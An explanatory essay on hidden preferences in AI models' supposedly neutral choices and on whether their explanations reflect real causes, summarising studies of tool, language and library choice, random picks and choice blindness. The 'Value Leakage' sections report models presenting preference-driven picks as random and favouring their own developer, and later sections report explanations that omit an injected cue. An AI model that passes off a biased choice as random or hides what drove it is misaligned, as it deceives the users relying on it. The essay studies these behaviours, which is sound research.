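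All seven models showed both kinds of bias. Their average distance from uniform was between 0.25 and 0.37 for tools and between 0.17 and 0.50 for positions. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the weakest bias towards particular tools and the strongest towards particular positions. Position generally mattered more when no tool stood out, as one would expect if models use position to break ties, as the decision makers do in Rubinstein and Salant's model.

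Blankenstein and colleagues found that the best predictor of a tool's popularity among models was how closely its description matched the request. When they replaced the description of the most popular tool in each group with random text, an average of about 42 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices moved to different tools. But the features they measured, including the description's length and readability, explained less than 40 percent of the variation in how often models chose each tool.

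Unlike numbers, the five tools are not interchangeable. All of them can handle the request, but their descriptions differ, and their speed, price and reliability may too. A model given only the descriptions could reasonably choose the tool whose description fits best. "Bias" in this experiment therefore means a departure from an equal split, some of which may be reasonable.

Blankenstein and colleagues' remedy is to separate finding the suitable tools from choosing among them. A second language model lists the tools that can do the job, and a program then picks one at random. The lists almost never included an unsuitable tool, but they left out about 11 percent of the suitable ones. The remedy made the choices much more even, although GPT-4.1 mini still used one weather tool less than the others. Blankenstein and colleagues suggest that the model may have had trouble using that tool correctly,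 in which case the tool was not equivalent to the others for that model, even though it was nominally able to do the same job.

### Programming languages and libraries

Programmers can often solve a small task equally well in several languages. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tasks that didn't specify a language. Each model used Python for 90 to 97 percent of them. The choice was probably harmless on many of these tasks.

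Twist and colleagues then asked the models for the initial code for five projects to which Python is poorly suited, such as a trading platform that must react quickly. Languages like C++ and Rust usually run much faster. They collected 100 responses from each model for each project. Python was the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model used Rust. When they asked the models to rank languages for the same projects, the top recommendation matched the language the model used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations.

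These options are not equal, because a request for a trading platform with little delay makes speed a requirement, and a slow program may be unacceptable. Choosing Python out of habit can therefore produce a worse answer here than on a small task where the choice of language is arbitrary. Twist and colleagues also note that the habit has advantages, because Python is easy to read and familiar tools often lead to code that works.

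The models were similarly consistent in their use of libraries (collections of ready-made code). They used NumPy, a library for numerical work, in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. The researchers told the models to use an outside library, which could have inflated this number, but found similar preferences with less strict prompts. A solution that differs from the reference may also be as good.

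For a web server, 88 percent of responses used the older library Flask and 9 percent used the newer FastAPI. Twist and colleagues treat FastAPI as an overlooked alternative because its popularity on GitHub is growing faster than Flask's. That growth suggests FastAPI is a serious option, but it doesn't establish that the two are equally suitable for this server.

### Allocation problems with several solutions

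Some problems have many solutions that all pass a precise mathematical test but treat people differently. Suppose two doctors, Ada and Ben, need jobs at two hospitals, North and South. Ada prefers North and Ben prefers South, but North prefers Ben and South prefers Ada. A matching is stable if no doctor and hospital would both rather have each other than their current matches. It is therefore stable to send each doctor to their favourite hospital, since neither doctor would agree to move, or to give each hospital its favourite doctor, since neither hospital would agree to a change.

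A market can have many stable matchings. If ten such groups of four join one market and everyone ranks the members of their own group first, each group has two stable outcomes, so the market has at least 2^10 = 1,024 stable matchings. *Fair Stable Matching* (2026) describes three ways to choose among them, which are to minimise everyone's total dissatisfaction, the dissatisfaction of the worst-off participant, or the difference in dissatisfaction between the two sides. In larger markets, these measures can lead to different choices. The two matchings in Ada and Ben's market tie on all three, so the only remaining choice is whether to favour the doctors or the hospitals.

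In the standard algorithm, one side makes offers and the other provisionally keeps the best offer it has received. The side making the offers ends up with the best result it could have in any stable matching. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* found that when a prompt named no objective, models generally tried to use the standard algorithm for that type of problem. When matching doctors with hospitals, choosing which side makes the offers therefore also determines which side benefits, even if the request gave no reason to favour either.

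The same study asked four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which of two bundles of items a person would prefer. The prompt contained only the person's ranking of the individual items. Suppose one bundle contains the person's first and fourth choices, and the other contains the second and third. The ranking doesn't determine the preferred bundle, because that depends on how much more the person likes their first choice than the others.

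The models nearly always named the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when it held only that item and the other bundle held 20. In 70 to 100 percent of replies, depending on the model, they applied this rule without saying that it was an assumption. The researchers repeated 60 comparisons with two of the models at a setting that removes nearly all randomness from their replies, and neither model ever answered that the information was insufficient. The models therefore use the rule consistently, and random sampling does not explain it.

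Every number from 1 to 30 is a correct reply to the request for a number, but in these comparisons the person may prefer one of the bundles, so naming the other would be a mistake. The ranking doesn't determine the answer, and saying so is the only reply it supports. *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* recommends asking for the missing criterion in such cases, or giving a conditional answer, such as "the first bundle, if getting the top choice matters most". By that paper's strict definition, replying 17 to a request for a number would also be biased, because nothing in the request ranks 17 above 16. But the person who asked for a number has already said that any of the thirty will do, so there is nothing to clarify.

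## Testing a supposedly neutral choice for an unstated preference

Blankenstein and colleagues rotated their lists of tools so that each tool came first equally often. In this kind of counterfactual test, researchers keep the task fixed, change one feature that should not affect the answer, and compare many runs of each version. If the answers shift more than chance would explain, the feature influenced them, whether or not the system mentioned it.

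Suppose a user asks three models to choose between a museum and a hike. Each model answers 100 times with the museum listed first and 100 times with the hike first.

| Model | Picks museum when museum is first | Picks museum when hike is first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| B | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| C | 80 | 60 | 70 |

The three models look identical when the museum is listed first. Swapping the order shows that A favours whatever comes first, B favours the museum, and C does both. If position helps both options equally, averaging the two columns removes its effect, and half the difference between the columns measures that effect (30 points for A, 0 for B and 10 for C). A fair chooser's average over 200 runs would fall between 43 and 57 about 95 percent of the time, so luck is a poor explanation for C's average of 70.

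### Breaking ties between leisure activities

In *Value Leakage* (2026), Betley, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether language models' preferences influence choices that are supposed to be random. They listed 100 weekend activities for a group of friends in Los Angeles, from a hike in a state park to a hunting trip, all legal for adults in California. They asked each model to rate every activity from 0 to 100 by its own preference, 20 times each, using five wordings. In separate conversations, they told the model that the friends were split between two activities and wanted it to pick one completely at random. They drew 10,000 random pairs, so each activity appeared about 200 times.

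A model that picks at random will choose each activity in about half of the pairs that include it, regardless of how it rated that activity, so the correlation between ratings and selection rates should be close to zero. Betley and colleagues also repeated the experiment with two tools, a clock that gives the time to a millionth of a second and a fair coin flip.

| Model and reasoning setting | No tool | Clock | Coin flip |
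|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, extra high | 0.68 | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 0.61 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, extra high | 0.46 | −0.24 | −0.10 |

A correlation of 0.82 means that GPT-5.5's selection rates closely followed the ratings, not that it picked its preferred activity 82 percent of the time. A model whose rates ranged only from 35 to 65 percent could have the same correlation. With the coin flip, none of the correlations differed significantly from zero. The two Claude models also showed no bias at their maximum reasoning setting, even without a tool.

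When the models used the clock, they often chose the rule after seeing the time. The clock could have worked as well as the coin if they had decided in advance that, say, an even last digit means the first option. Claude Opus 4.7 had rated climbing Mount Baldy at 73 and bottle service at a nightclub at 20.5. In one run, it let an even number stand for the first option, which was Mount Baldy. In another, that rule would have selected the nightclub, so it used a different rule and picked Mount Baldy again. The coin leaves less room for this, perhaps because heads usually stands for the first option. A random source therefore makes a choice fair only if the rule is set beforehand, and a user could set it in the request.

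The models may have been trying to protect the friends rather than following their own tastes. To check, Betley and colleagues had the models rate how good each activity would be for the user's welfare and reputation. These ratings closely resembled the preference ratings, so they calculated how well each set predicted the picks after controlling for the other. For GPT-5.5 with the clock, the remaining correlation was 0.35 for preference and −0.01 for welfare. Without a tool, both predicted the picks (0.49 and 0.40), and for Claude Opus 4.8 welfare was the better predictor (0.35 against 0.14). Preference usually predicted the picks better, but the experiment doesn't rule out concern for the user.

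### How often the models disclosed the bias

A single pick doesn't show whether the model's preference decided it, so disclosure is hard to measure. Betley and colleagues estimated the number of biased runs, then calculated the minimum number of those that were misleading. If a model picks its preferred activity in 70 of 100 runs, they infer that 40 runs were biased and 60 were fair, with 30 of the fair runs producing the preferred activity by chance. If the model presents its pick as random in 50 of those 70 runs, at most 30 of the 50 can be fair, so at least 20 biased runs were misleading.

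Even by this lenient count, the models rarely admitted to bias in the reasoning they wrote before answering, and almost never in their replies to the user. The models usually called the pick random or warned that a language model cannot be perfectly random. In many cases, a model deliberately chose one activity in its reasoning and then presented it to the user as a random pick. For most of the models, the researchers could see only summaries of the reasoning. When they examined the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 on this task, they found no admissions of bias.

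The paper's other tasks tested whether models shift their estimates when a donation depends on the result, whether they favour their own developer in forecasts, career advice and grading, and whether they try harder to send money to recipients they prefer. Each task revealed a bias in at least some models.

Betley and colleagues warn against using these results to rank models. They developed most of the tasks by trying them on Claude models, which probably makes Claude look worse, although they first tried the leisure task on GPT-5.4. A model may also show little bias because it lacks the value in question, rather than because it keeps its values out of its answers.

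A student project, *Counterfactual resampling to analyse model behaviour*, brought the test closer to individual runs, using the donation task and the model Qwen3.5. In this task the model estimates a quantity, such as the number of stitches of one type in all the crochet shawls owned by Germans. The prompt adds that an estimate on one side of a threshold will send money to a good cause, and an estimate on the other side will send it to a bad cause. The threshold is the model's median estimate when the prompt doesn't mention a donation, so about half of its estimates would normally exceed it.

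The project cut the model's reasoning short and had it finish about 25 times under each of three prompts. In one example, the cut came about a fifth of the way through, before the model had written any estimate. Under the original prompt, which rewarded a high number, 22 of 25 completions ended with an estimate above the threshold. With the two causes swapped, 8 of 25 did. With no donation in the prompt, 19 of 24 did, so the unfinished reasoning already tended to lead to a high number.

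Across 250 conversations, the first fifth of the reasoning accounted for about 88 percent of the bias. But when the prompt included no donation, Qwen3.5's reasoning still leaned clearly one way or the other about two-thirds of the time, split roughly evenly between the two directions. So a lean in one conversation doesn't prove that the donation caused it.

### Models that say they are choosing at random

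A hidden preference matters more when the options are people. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) gave open-weight models choices that the facts in the prompt could not settle. One example is whether a school should hire Mary or James to teach mathematics, with no other information about either. The main analysis covered ten models and five sets of questions, with 25 responses to each prompt and the options presented in both orders.

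Marcuzzi and colleagues searched by keyword for responses that described the choice as random, then checked whether the model picked the same option after they swapped the order. The two picks would match half the time if they were random, never if the model always took the first position, and every time if it always took James. In the gender tests, they matched more than 55 percent of the time in 45 of the 50 combinations of model and question set, and less than 45 percent of the time in the other five.

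A moderate agreement rate can come from a strong preference. If a model picks James 80 percent of the time in either order, two picks agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of cases. A rate of 50 percent wouldn't prove that the choices were random, because a model could get it by always taking the first position on half the questions and always taking the man on the rest. The keyword search is also crude, as Marcuzzi and colleagues acknowledge.

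They therefore tested this more directly by telling the models to answer at random. On questions about who should receive an advantage, Llama 3.1 70B had favoured women by 77 percentage points without this instruction. With it, the gap was still 72 points, which means the model chose the woman about 86 percent of the time. Some newer models did much better. When asked which of two sentences described the odder situation, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had favoured the one that went against a gender stereotype by 57 points. With the instruction, it favoured the other sentence by 5 points. But when asked whether a man or a woman was more likely to have written a toxic sentence, the same model still picked the man more often, by 22 points, down from 88 without the instruction.

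### When a small bonus does not settle the choice

A swap test can reveal a lean towards one option, but it doesn't measure how strong the lean is or whether the options were tied to begin with. Adding a small bonus to one option, like the penny taped to a candy, can help with both. But many comparisons are harder than choosing between two candies. *The Possibility of Parity*, by the philosopher Ruth Chang, gives the examples of choosing between a career in accounting and one in skydiving, or between an afternoon at a museum and one hiking in the woods.

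*Parity of Value* (2007) sets out her small-improvement argument using Mozart and Michelangelo. Suppose neither was the greater creative genius. A slightly more creative Mozart would be greater than the real one, but he still wouldn't be greater than Michelangelo. If the two had been exactly equal, any improvement would have put Mozart ahead. So they weren't equal, even though neither was greater.

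Philosophers disagree about what relation is left. Chang says the two are "on a par", which she considers a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Joseph Raz takes such cases as a sign that the options can't be compared at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, he reserves "incommensurable" for options that cannot be ranked. In *The small improvement argument* (2008), Espinoza objects that the argument doesn't establish incomparability in this strict sense, because "better than" may be vague.

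To use the test on a model, a researcher has to change the request. If the friends ask for a random pick, free parking at the museum should make no difference. If they ask for a recommendation, it should settle an exact tie. When it doesn't, the options may be incomparable, the model may be insensitive to the bonus, or an unstated preference for the hike may outweigh it. Three comparisons, each repeated in both orders, would help to separate these explanations:

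| Explanation | Museum with bonus, or museum | Museum with bonus, or hike | Museum, or hike with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact tie | Museum with bonus | Museum with bonus | Hike with bonus |
| Bonus has no effect | No clear winner | Same as without the bonus | Same as without the bonus |
| Strong preference for the hike | Museum with bonus | Hike | Hike with bonus |
| Incomparable options | Museum with bonus | No clear winner | No clear winner |

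The researcher could then raise the bonus until the system chooses the museum more often, to measure how strong any preference for the hike is. Small effects take many runs to detect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift from 50 to 55 percent, a researcher needs about 1,600 runs of each version.

The results would still not distinguish between some explanations. A model with only a tie-breaking habit, like that of Pettigrew's shopper, could recommend the outdoor activity whenever the reasons don't settle the matter, and its results would match those of a model with a strong preference for the hike. Vagueness of the kind Espinoza describes could also produce the same results as incomparability.

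### Interpreting a bias, or the lack of one

When a test finds no bias, the system may have no preference about the feature the test varied. GPT models gave similar forecasts whether the prompt mentioned OpenAI or another company, but they may not favour OpenAI. The leisure experiment avoids much of this problem because it measures preferences separately. The Claude models rated some activities well above others, so finding no bias at their maximum reasoning setting is better evidence that they kept those preferences out of their picks.

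A bias can be stable without reflecting a value. Betley and colleagues use "value" for a preference that follows from a general principle, such as wanting good causes to receive money. A habit of picking the first option or answering 17 doesn't qualify. They acknowledge that inferring values from behaviour risks attributing the wrong ones.

*Value Leakage* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 thought the AI bubble less likely to burst when the user was considering an investment in Anthropic, Claude's developer, than when the company was OpenAI. A commenter on the post at the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, reanalysed the data and found that the size of the gap varied about fivefold across the three wordings of the question. If one treats those wordings as a sample of all the ways to ask the question, the gap is no longer statistically significant.

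The commenter also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, gave its lowest estimates for Anthropic too, so the companies' circumstances might explain some of Claude's bias. Johannes Treutlein, one of the paper's authors, agreed that more wordings would have been better. He replied that models sometimes treat the question as partly about the named company, but that this explains Gemini's bias and not Claude's. Claude models also favoured Anthropic in tasks where the question was less ambiguous.

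A real preference may affect some tasks and not others. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) reports small differences in accuracy favouring preferred entities in two models, the opposite in one and no effect in two others. It found no significant effects on tasks in which the models acted as agents. In an exploratory experiment by Betley and colleagues, however, models had to send money with a tool that always failed. They generally tried more times when they had rated the recipient highly. The correlation between rating and number of attempts ranged from 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8.

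## Whether the stated reasons explain the choice

Asking a system why it made a choice may not reveal the reason, even though it is the simplest method. The models that picked weekend activities almost never disclosed their bias to the user. People's explanations of their own choices can also be wrong, and psychologists have studied this for decades.

### Stockings and swapped faces

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but when the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

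Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices by judging what would plausibly cause them, rather than by observing the actual causes. On this account, people are right only when the true cause happens to be a plausible one. Quality is a plausible reason for choosing stockings, unlike position. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

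Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, repeat a criticism that Smith and Miller first made in 1978. Shoppers usually look at items one at a time, from left to right. If they prefer each new pair unless it seems worse than the previous one, they will choose the right-most of several identical pairs, even though they consider only quality. Newell and Shanks compare this to choosing a flat seen on Thursday after seeing others earlier in the week. Nobody would say that the day had unconsciously influenced that choice. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that sceptics confuse the decision process, which people may be able to observe, with the causes of that process.

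This criticism may support the shoppers' account of how they decided, but quality doesn't explain why they chose the right-most pair, because the pairs didn't differ in quality. The order of comparison, together with a rule that gave ties to the later pair, favoured the right-most one.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, recall another of Smith and Miller's objections, that the effect of position shows up only in a group and so can't establish what any one shopper knew about their own choice. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, avoided this problem by recording each person's choice and then secretly swapping what they had chosen.

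In one experiment, 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13 percent) at the time, and at most 26 percent when the researchers also counted what participants said afterwards. Raters found the explanations of swapped choices as detailed, emotional and confident as those of unswapped choices. Some explanations of swapped choices mentioned features that only the substituted face had, so they can't have described the original reasons. Others fitted only the original face, as when a participant holding a photograph of a solemn woman praised her smile.

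Researchers call this effect choice blindness, but people can notice a swap without reporting it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran two similar experiments and measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not the person reported the swap, and Grassi and colleagues conclude that people often notice and say nothing. However, some of their comparisons involve few people, and pupils might widen before a person is aware of anything wrong.

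People also seem to remember their original answers even when they fail to notice that those answers have been changed. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, had 88 people rate faces on a ten-point scale, then asked them to justify some ratings, three of which the researchers had altered by three points. Participants missed nearly 41 percent of the alterations. But when they learned that some ratings were false and tried to recall their own, they gave the altered figure in only 3 percent of trials.

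These results weaken the claim that people don't know what they chose, but they don't restore confidence in the explanations. Someone who notices the swap and still defends the face they didn't choose is giving reasons that didn't lead to their choice.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated the experiment with a task that companies use to collect training data for language models. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses and chose the better one. On four of each participant's trials, the page that asked for a justification showed the rejected response labelled as the participant's choice. Participants reported only 9 percent of the 200 swaps.

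One participant had chosen a response explaining how Venus, the morning star, came to be associated with the devil, but justified the choice by praising a statement found only in the other response, that Lucifer is the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. Other justifications matched the response the person had originally chosen, and some were too vague to match either. Nine people reported none of their swaps but described the trick afterwards, which fits Grassi and colleagues' account.

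Wu also tested 15 language models by telling them they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine of them accepted the false claim in at most 1.5 percent of trials. But some models seemed to depend on their written reasons to notice the error. When DeepSeek-R1's first reply contained only its choice, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Removing the reasoning significantly raised acceptance in four of the 15 models, while six still corrected the error almost every time.

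### A secret choice that did not exist

Unlike the people in these experiments, who had made a choice before anyone asked about it, a language model can explain a choice it never made. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gave two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a list of ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When asked in a later message which option they had chosen, the models gave answers that varied across all ten.

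A model's weights don't change during a conversation, so its internal state depends only on the text so far. That text was the same in every run up to "DONE", so the state was the same too, and it can't have held a choice of 3 in one run and 7 in another. The runs could differ only later, when the software drew an answer at random.

The models' answers were consistent with a secret choice when the conversation contained one. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models assigned that option a probability of about 99.9 percent. In another version, the software drew a choice at random according to the model's probabilities and added it to the conversation. The model's later answers matched that choice in about 99 percent of branches, which are separate continuations from the same point.

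The explanations also depended on which choice had been written. A model that had "chosen" 3 gave a reason for 3, and it would have given a reason for 7 if the draw had produced 7. Such a reason might describe a general tendency of the model, but it can't explain why one run produced 3 and another 7, because the two runs were identical until the draw.

In a control condition, the prompt told the models that they had chosen option 8 because it is even-numbered, and the models repeated that reason. This shows that they can report a reason when the text contains one, so the explanations in the other condition don't reflect a general inability to do so. It doesn't show that they can report what caused a choice, because Shkolnikov had written both the choice and the reason into the prompt.

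The experiment doesn't rule out every hidden choice. A model that writes private reasoning before it answers could record a choice there and refer back to it in later answers. A model might also strongly favour one option, but it would favour the same one in every run with that text.

### What an explanation leaves out

Sometimes researchers know what caused an answer because they introduced the cause themselves. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave language models 2,116 multiple-choice questions, each with a sentence saying that an expert had settled on a particular answer, which was always wrong. The sentence made the three main models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to give that answer. When the models explained their answers, they mentioned the expert's opinion as a reason in only 0.4 to 6.4 percent of cases.

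Comparing runs with and without the sentence proves that it influenced the answers overall, but not that it decided each one. Without it, the models gave the same wrong answer about 22 percent of the time. So roughly a quarter of the answers that agreed with the expert would probably have done so anyway, and an explanation of one of those answers might be accurate even if it doesn't mention the expert.

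The explanation also can't show whether the model used the expert's opinion while writing it. The model may have built a plausible case from the answer alone, or the opinion may have shaped the explanation without being mentioned. Both processes could produce the same text, so telling them apart requires evidence from inside the network.

Such evidence can easily mislead. In one test, Eftekharizadeh copied internal activity from the computation that produced the answer into the one that produced the explanation. This shifted the probabilities of the explanation's next words by 0.194 on the study's scale. Activity from a run in which the expert had named a different option shifted them by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from inserting outside activity, whatever it represented, so the shift is weak evidence that the explanation draws on the expert's opinion.

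In another test, Eftekharizadeh found a pattern of activity that predicted almost perfectly which option the expert had named. Editing the network along this pattern changed the probabilities at the start of the explanation. Eftekharizadeh then repeated the procedure with scrambled labels, which gave a pattern with no real information about the expert's choice. In the model with the largest effect, editing along the pattern from the scrambled labels still produced 61 to 76 percent of that effect.

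None of the three main models passed all the controls. A fourth passed on one measure, but that comparison used edits of unequal size. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the tests did not show that the explanations used the opinion, since the opinion could have influenced them by a route the tests missed.

More convincing evidence comes from changing one internal step and getting the specific result the explanation predicts. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A map of the model's internal features suggested it arrived first at "Texas" and then at "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the intermediate step had played no part, the edit should not have produced California's capital. However, the features came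 from a substitute network that imitates Claude, so the result depends partly on how accurately that network does so.

Some tests of an explanation don't check whether it is true. In a natural language autoencoder, one network translates a model's internal state into English, and a second tries to rebuild the state from the translation. Šekrst and Geld object that a description can pass this test merely by identifying the internal state. "The Lone Star State" identifies Texas as well as "the state where Dallas is", but only the second phrase helps explain how the model got from Dallas to Austin. A false account of what the internal state does could also pass if it identified the right internal state.

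### Why this rather than that

A true cause of a choice may still not explain it, because "Why did you choose this?" often means "Why this rather than that?" The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that answering the second question requires citing a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the history of the alternative.

Lipton's example is paresis, a late effect of untreated syphilis. If one man has paresis and another doesn't, syphilis explains the difference as long as the second man never had syphilis, even though only a minority of untreated patients develop paresis. But if both men had untreated syphilis, it doesn't explain why only one developed paresis.

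Quality could not explain the choices of the stocking shoppers who mentioned it, because all the pairs had the same quality. Syphilis likewise cannot explain a difference between two men who both have it. In Shkolnikov's control, the fact that 8 is even could explain choosing 8 rather than 9, but not 8 rather than 6. It therefore helps to name the alternative before asking for a reason.

### Four forms of explanation

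When a solution is rare, most of the alternatives fail. A correct explanation includes why the solution works and how the search reached it. For example, 97 is a factor of 8,051 because it divides that number evenly, and the search reached it by Fermat's method.

A system's success and its explanation need separate evidence, because a system can succeed without knowing why. Chacón Sartori (2026), *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, studied language models that were trying to make compiled programs run better. Their changes succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations matched the measurements. When the models adjusted the settings of a training process, the gap was 30 points in the other direction, so they often diagnosed a problem correctly but failed to fix it. The explanations sounded equally coherent in both tasks.

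Explaining an arbitrary pick means saying why the answer was acceptable and what settled the choice, such as a random seed, the order of a list or a habit. For example, "I wanted a candy, and this one was nearest" is a complete explanation. Praising the candy's flavour would not improve it, since the others taste the same.

When an unstated criterion decided the choice, the explanation has to name it. If a model favours activities it prefers, its explanation should include that preference, even if the activity it picked has other merits. If the criterion only makes a choice more likely, the accurate statement is that it probably decided this one. A habit of taking the first option is also an unstated criterion in the broad sense, so this form can overlap with the previous one. But unlike price or origin, which might matter to the user, an option's position in a list is not a merit.

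An explanation of a chance event gives the probabilities of its possible outcomes. Shkolnikov had models answer yes-or-no questions about an equipment log, and random sampling sometimes produced the false answer even though the model had given the true one a higher probability. When the sampling settings allowed the false answer, about one response in five was false. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 80 percent and "no" 20 percent, and random sampling produces "no". Looking for a reason the model favored "no" would be a mistake, because the model gave "yes" the higher probability.

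Philosophers disagree about whether these probabilities explain why the answer was "no" rather than "yes". David Lewis argued that we can explain a chance event by describing how it came about, but we can't explain why it happened instead of the alternative. The same history could have led to either outcome, so it doesn't contain the kind of difference Lipton requires.

Christopher Hitchcock has defended contrastive explanations of chance events, in which a factor can help explain why one outcome occurred rather than another if it changed the odds between them. If a confusing line in the log raised the probability of "no" from 1 to 20 percent, that line would help explain a "no" answer, even though "yes" was still more likely. Nothing about a fair coin toss favours either side, so on this view no factor explains why the coin landed heads rather than tails.

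The dispute matters less for most software, because its random numbers usually come from a seed. If an engineer has the seed and can reproduce the run, the seed explains why that run gave "no" and another gave "yes". The result then counts as an arbitrary pick with a known cause. If nobody recorded the seed, the probabilities may be the best explanation available.

### One of two equivalent libraries

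Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to read a file in an old format. Only two of the 60 libraries it can install, Alder and Birch, support that format, and they are equally fast and pass the same tests. The assistant uses Alder and says that Alder is reliable and well documented. Birch is too, so these reasons don't explain the choice. Since language models often strongly favor particular libraries, the programmer has good reason to investigate.

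We can explain why the assistant used Alder rather than one of the 58 unsuitable libraries in the same way we would explain a rare solution. Alder can read the format, and the assistant found it by searching for the format's name and testing the results. The record of its commands can confirm this explanation, but it would have applied equally if the assistant had chosen Birch.

To find out why the assistant chose Alder rather than Birch, the programmer repeats the request 100 times with Alder first in the search results and 100 times with Birch first. In another 100 runs, half in each order, the programmer swaps the names of the companies that maintain the two libraries. Each row below gives one possible set of results.

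| Alder chosen when listed first | Alder chosen when listed second | Alder chosen with maintainers swapped | Correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50 | Arbitrary pick: both libraries work, and the assistant takes the first one listed |
| 95 | 95 | 5 | Unstated criterion: the assistant favours the company that maintains Alder |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | Chance event: each library had a 50 percent chance, and the draw gave Alder |

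In the second row, the preference probably decided the original choice. It accounts for 90 of every 95 Alder choices, by the arithmetic that Betley and colleagues used to separate biased runs from fair ones. In the third row, if the seed was recorded and rerunning the request with it gave Alder again, the choice could count as an arbitrary pick with a known cause rather than a chance event.

The assistant might be able to give the explanation in the first row itself, because its record includes the order of the search results. The record may also include the maintainers' names, but the only way to see their influence is to change them and repeat the request. If the assistant writes "Both would work, so I'm taking the first one" before it installs Alder, the programmer still has to check whether that is true, and can do so by reversing the list.
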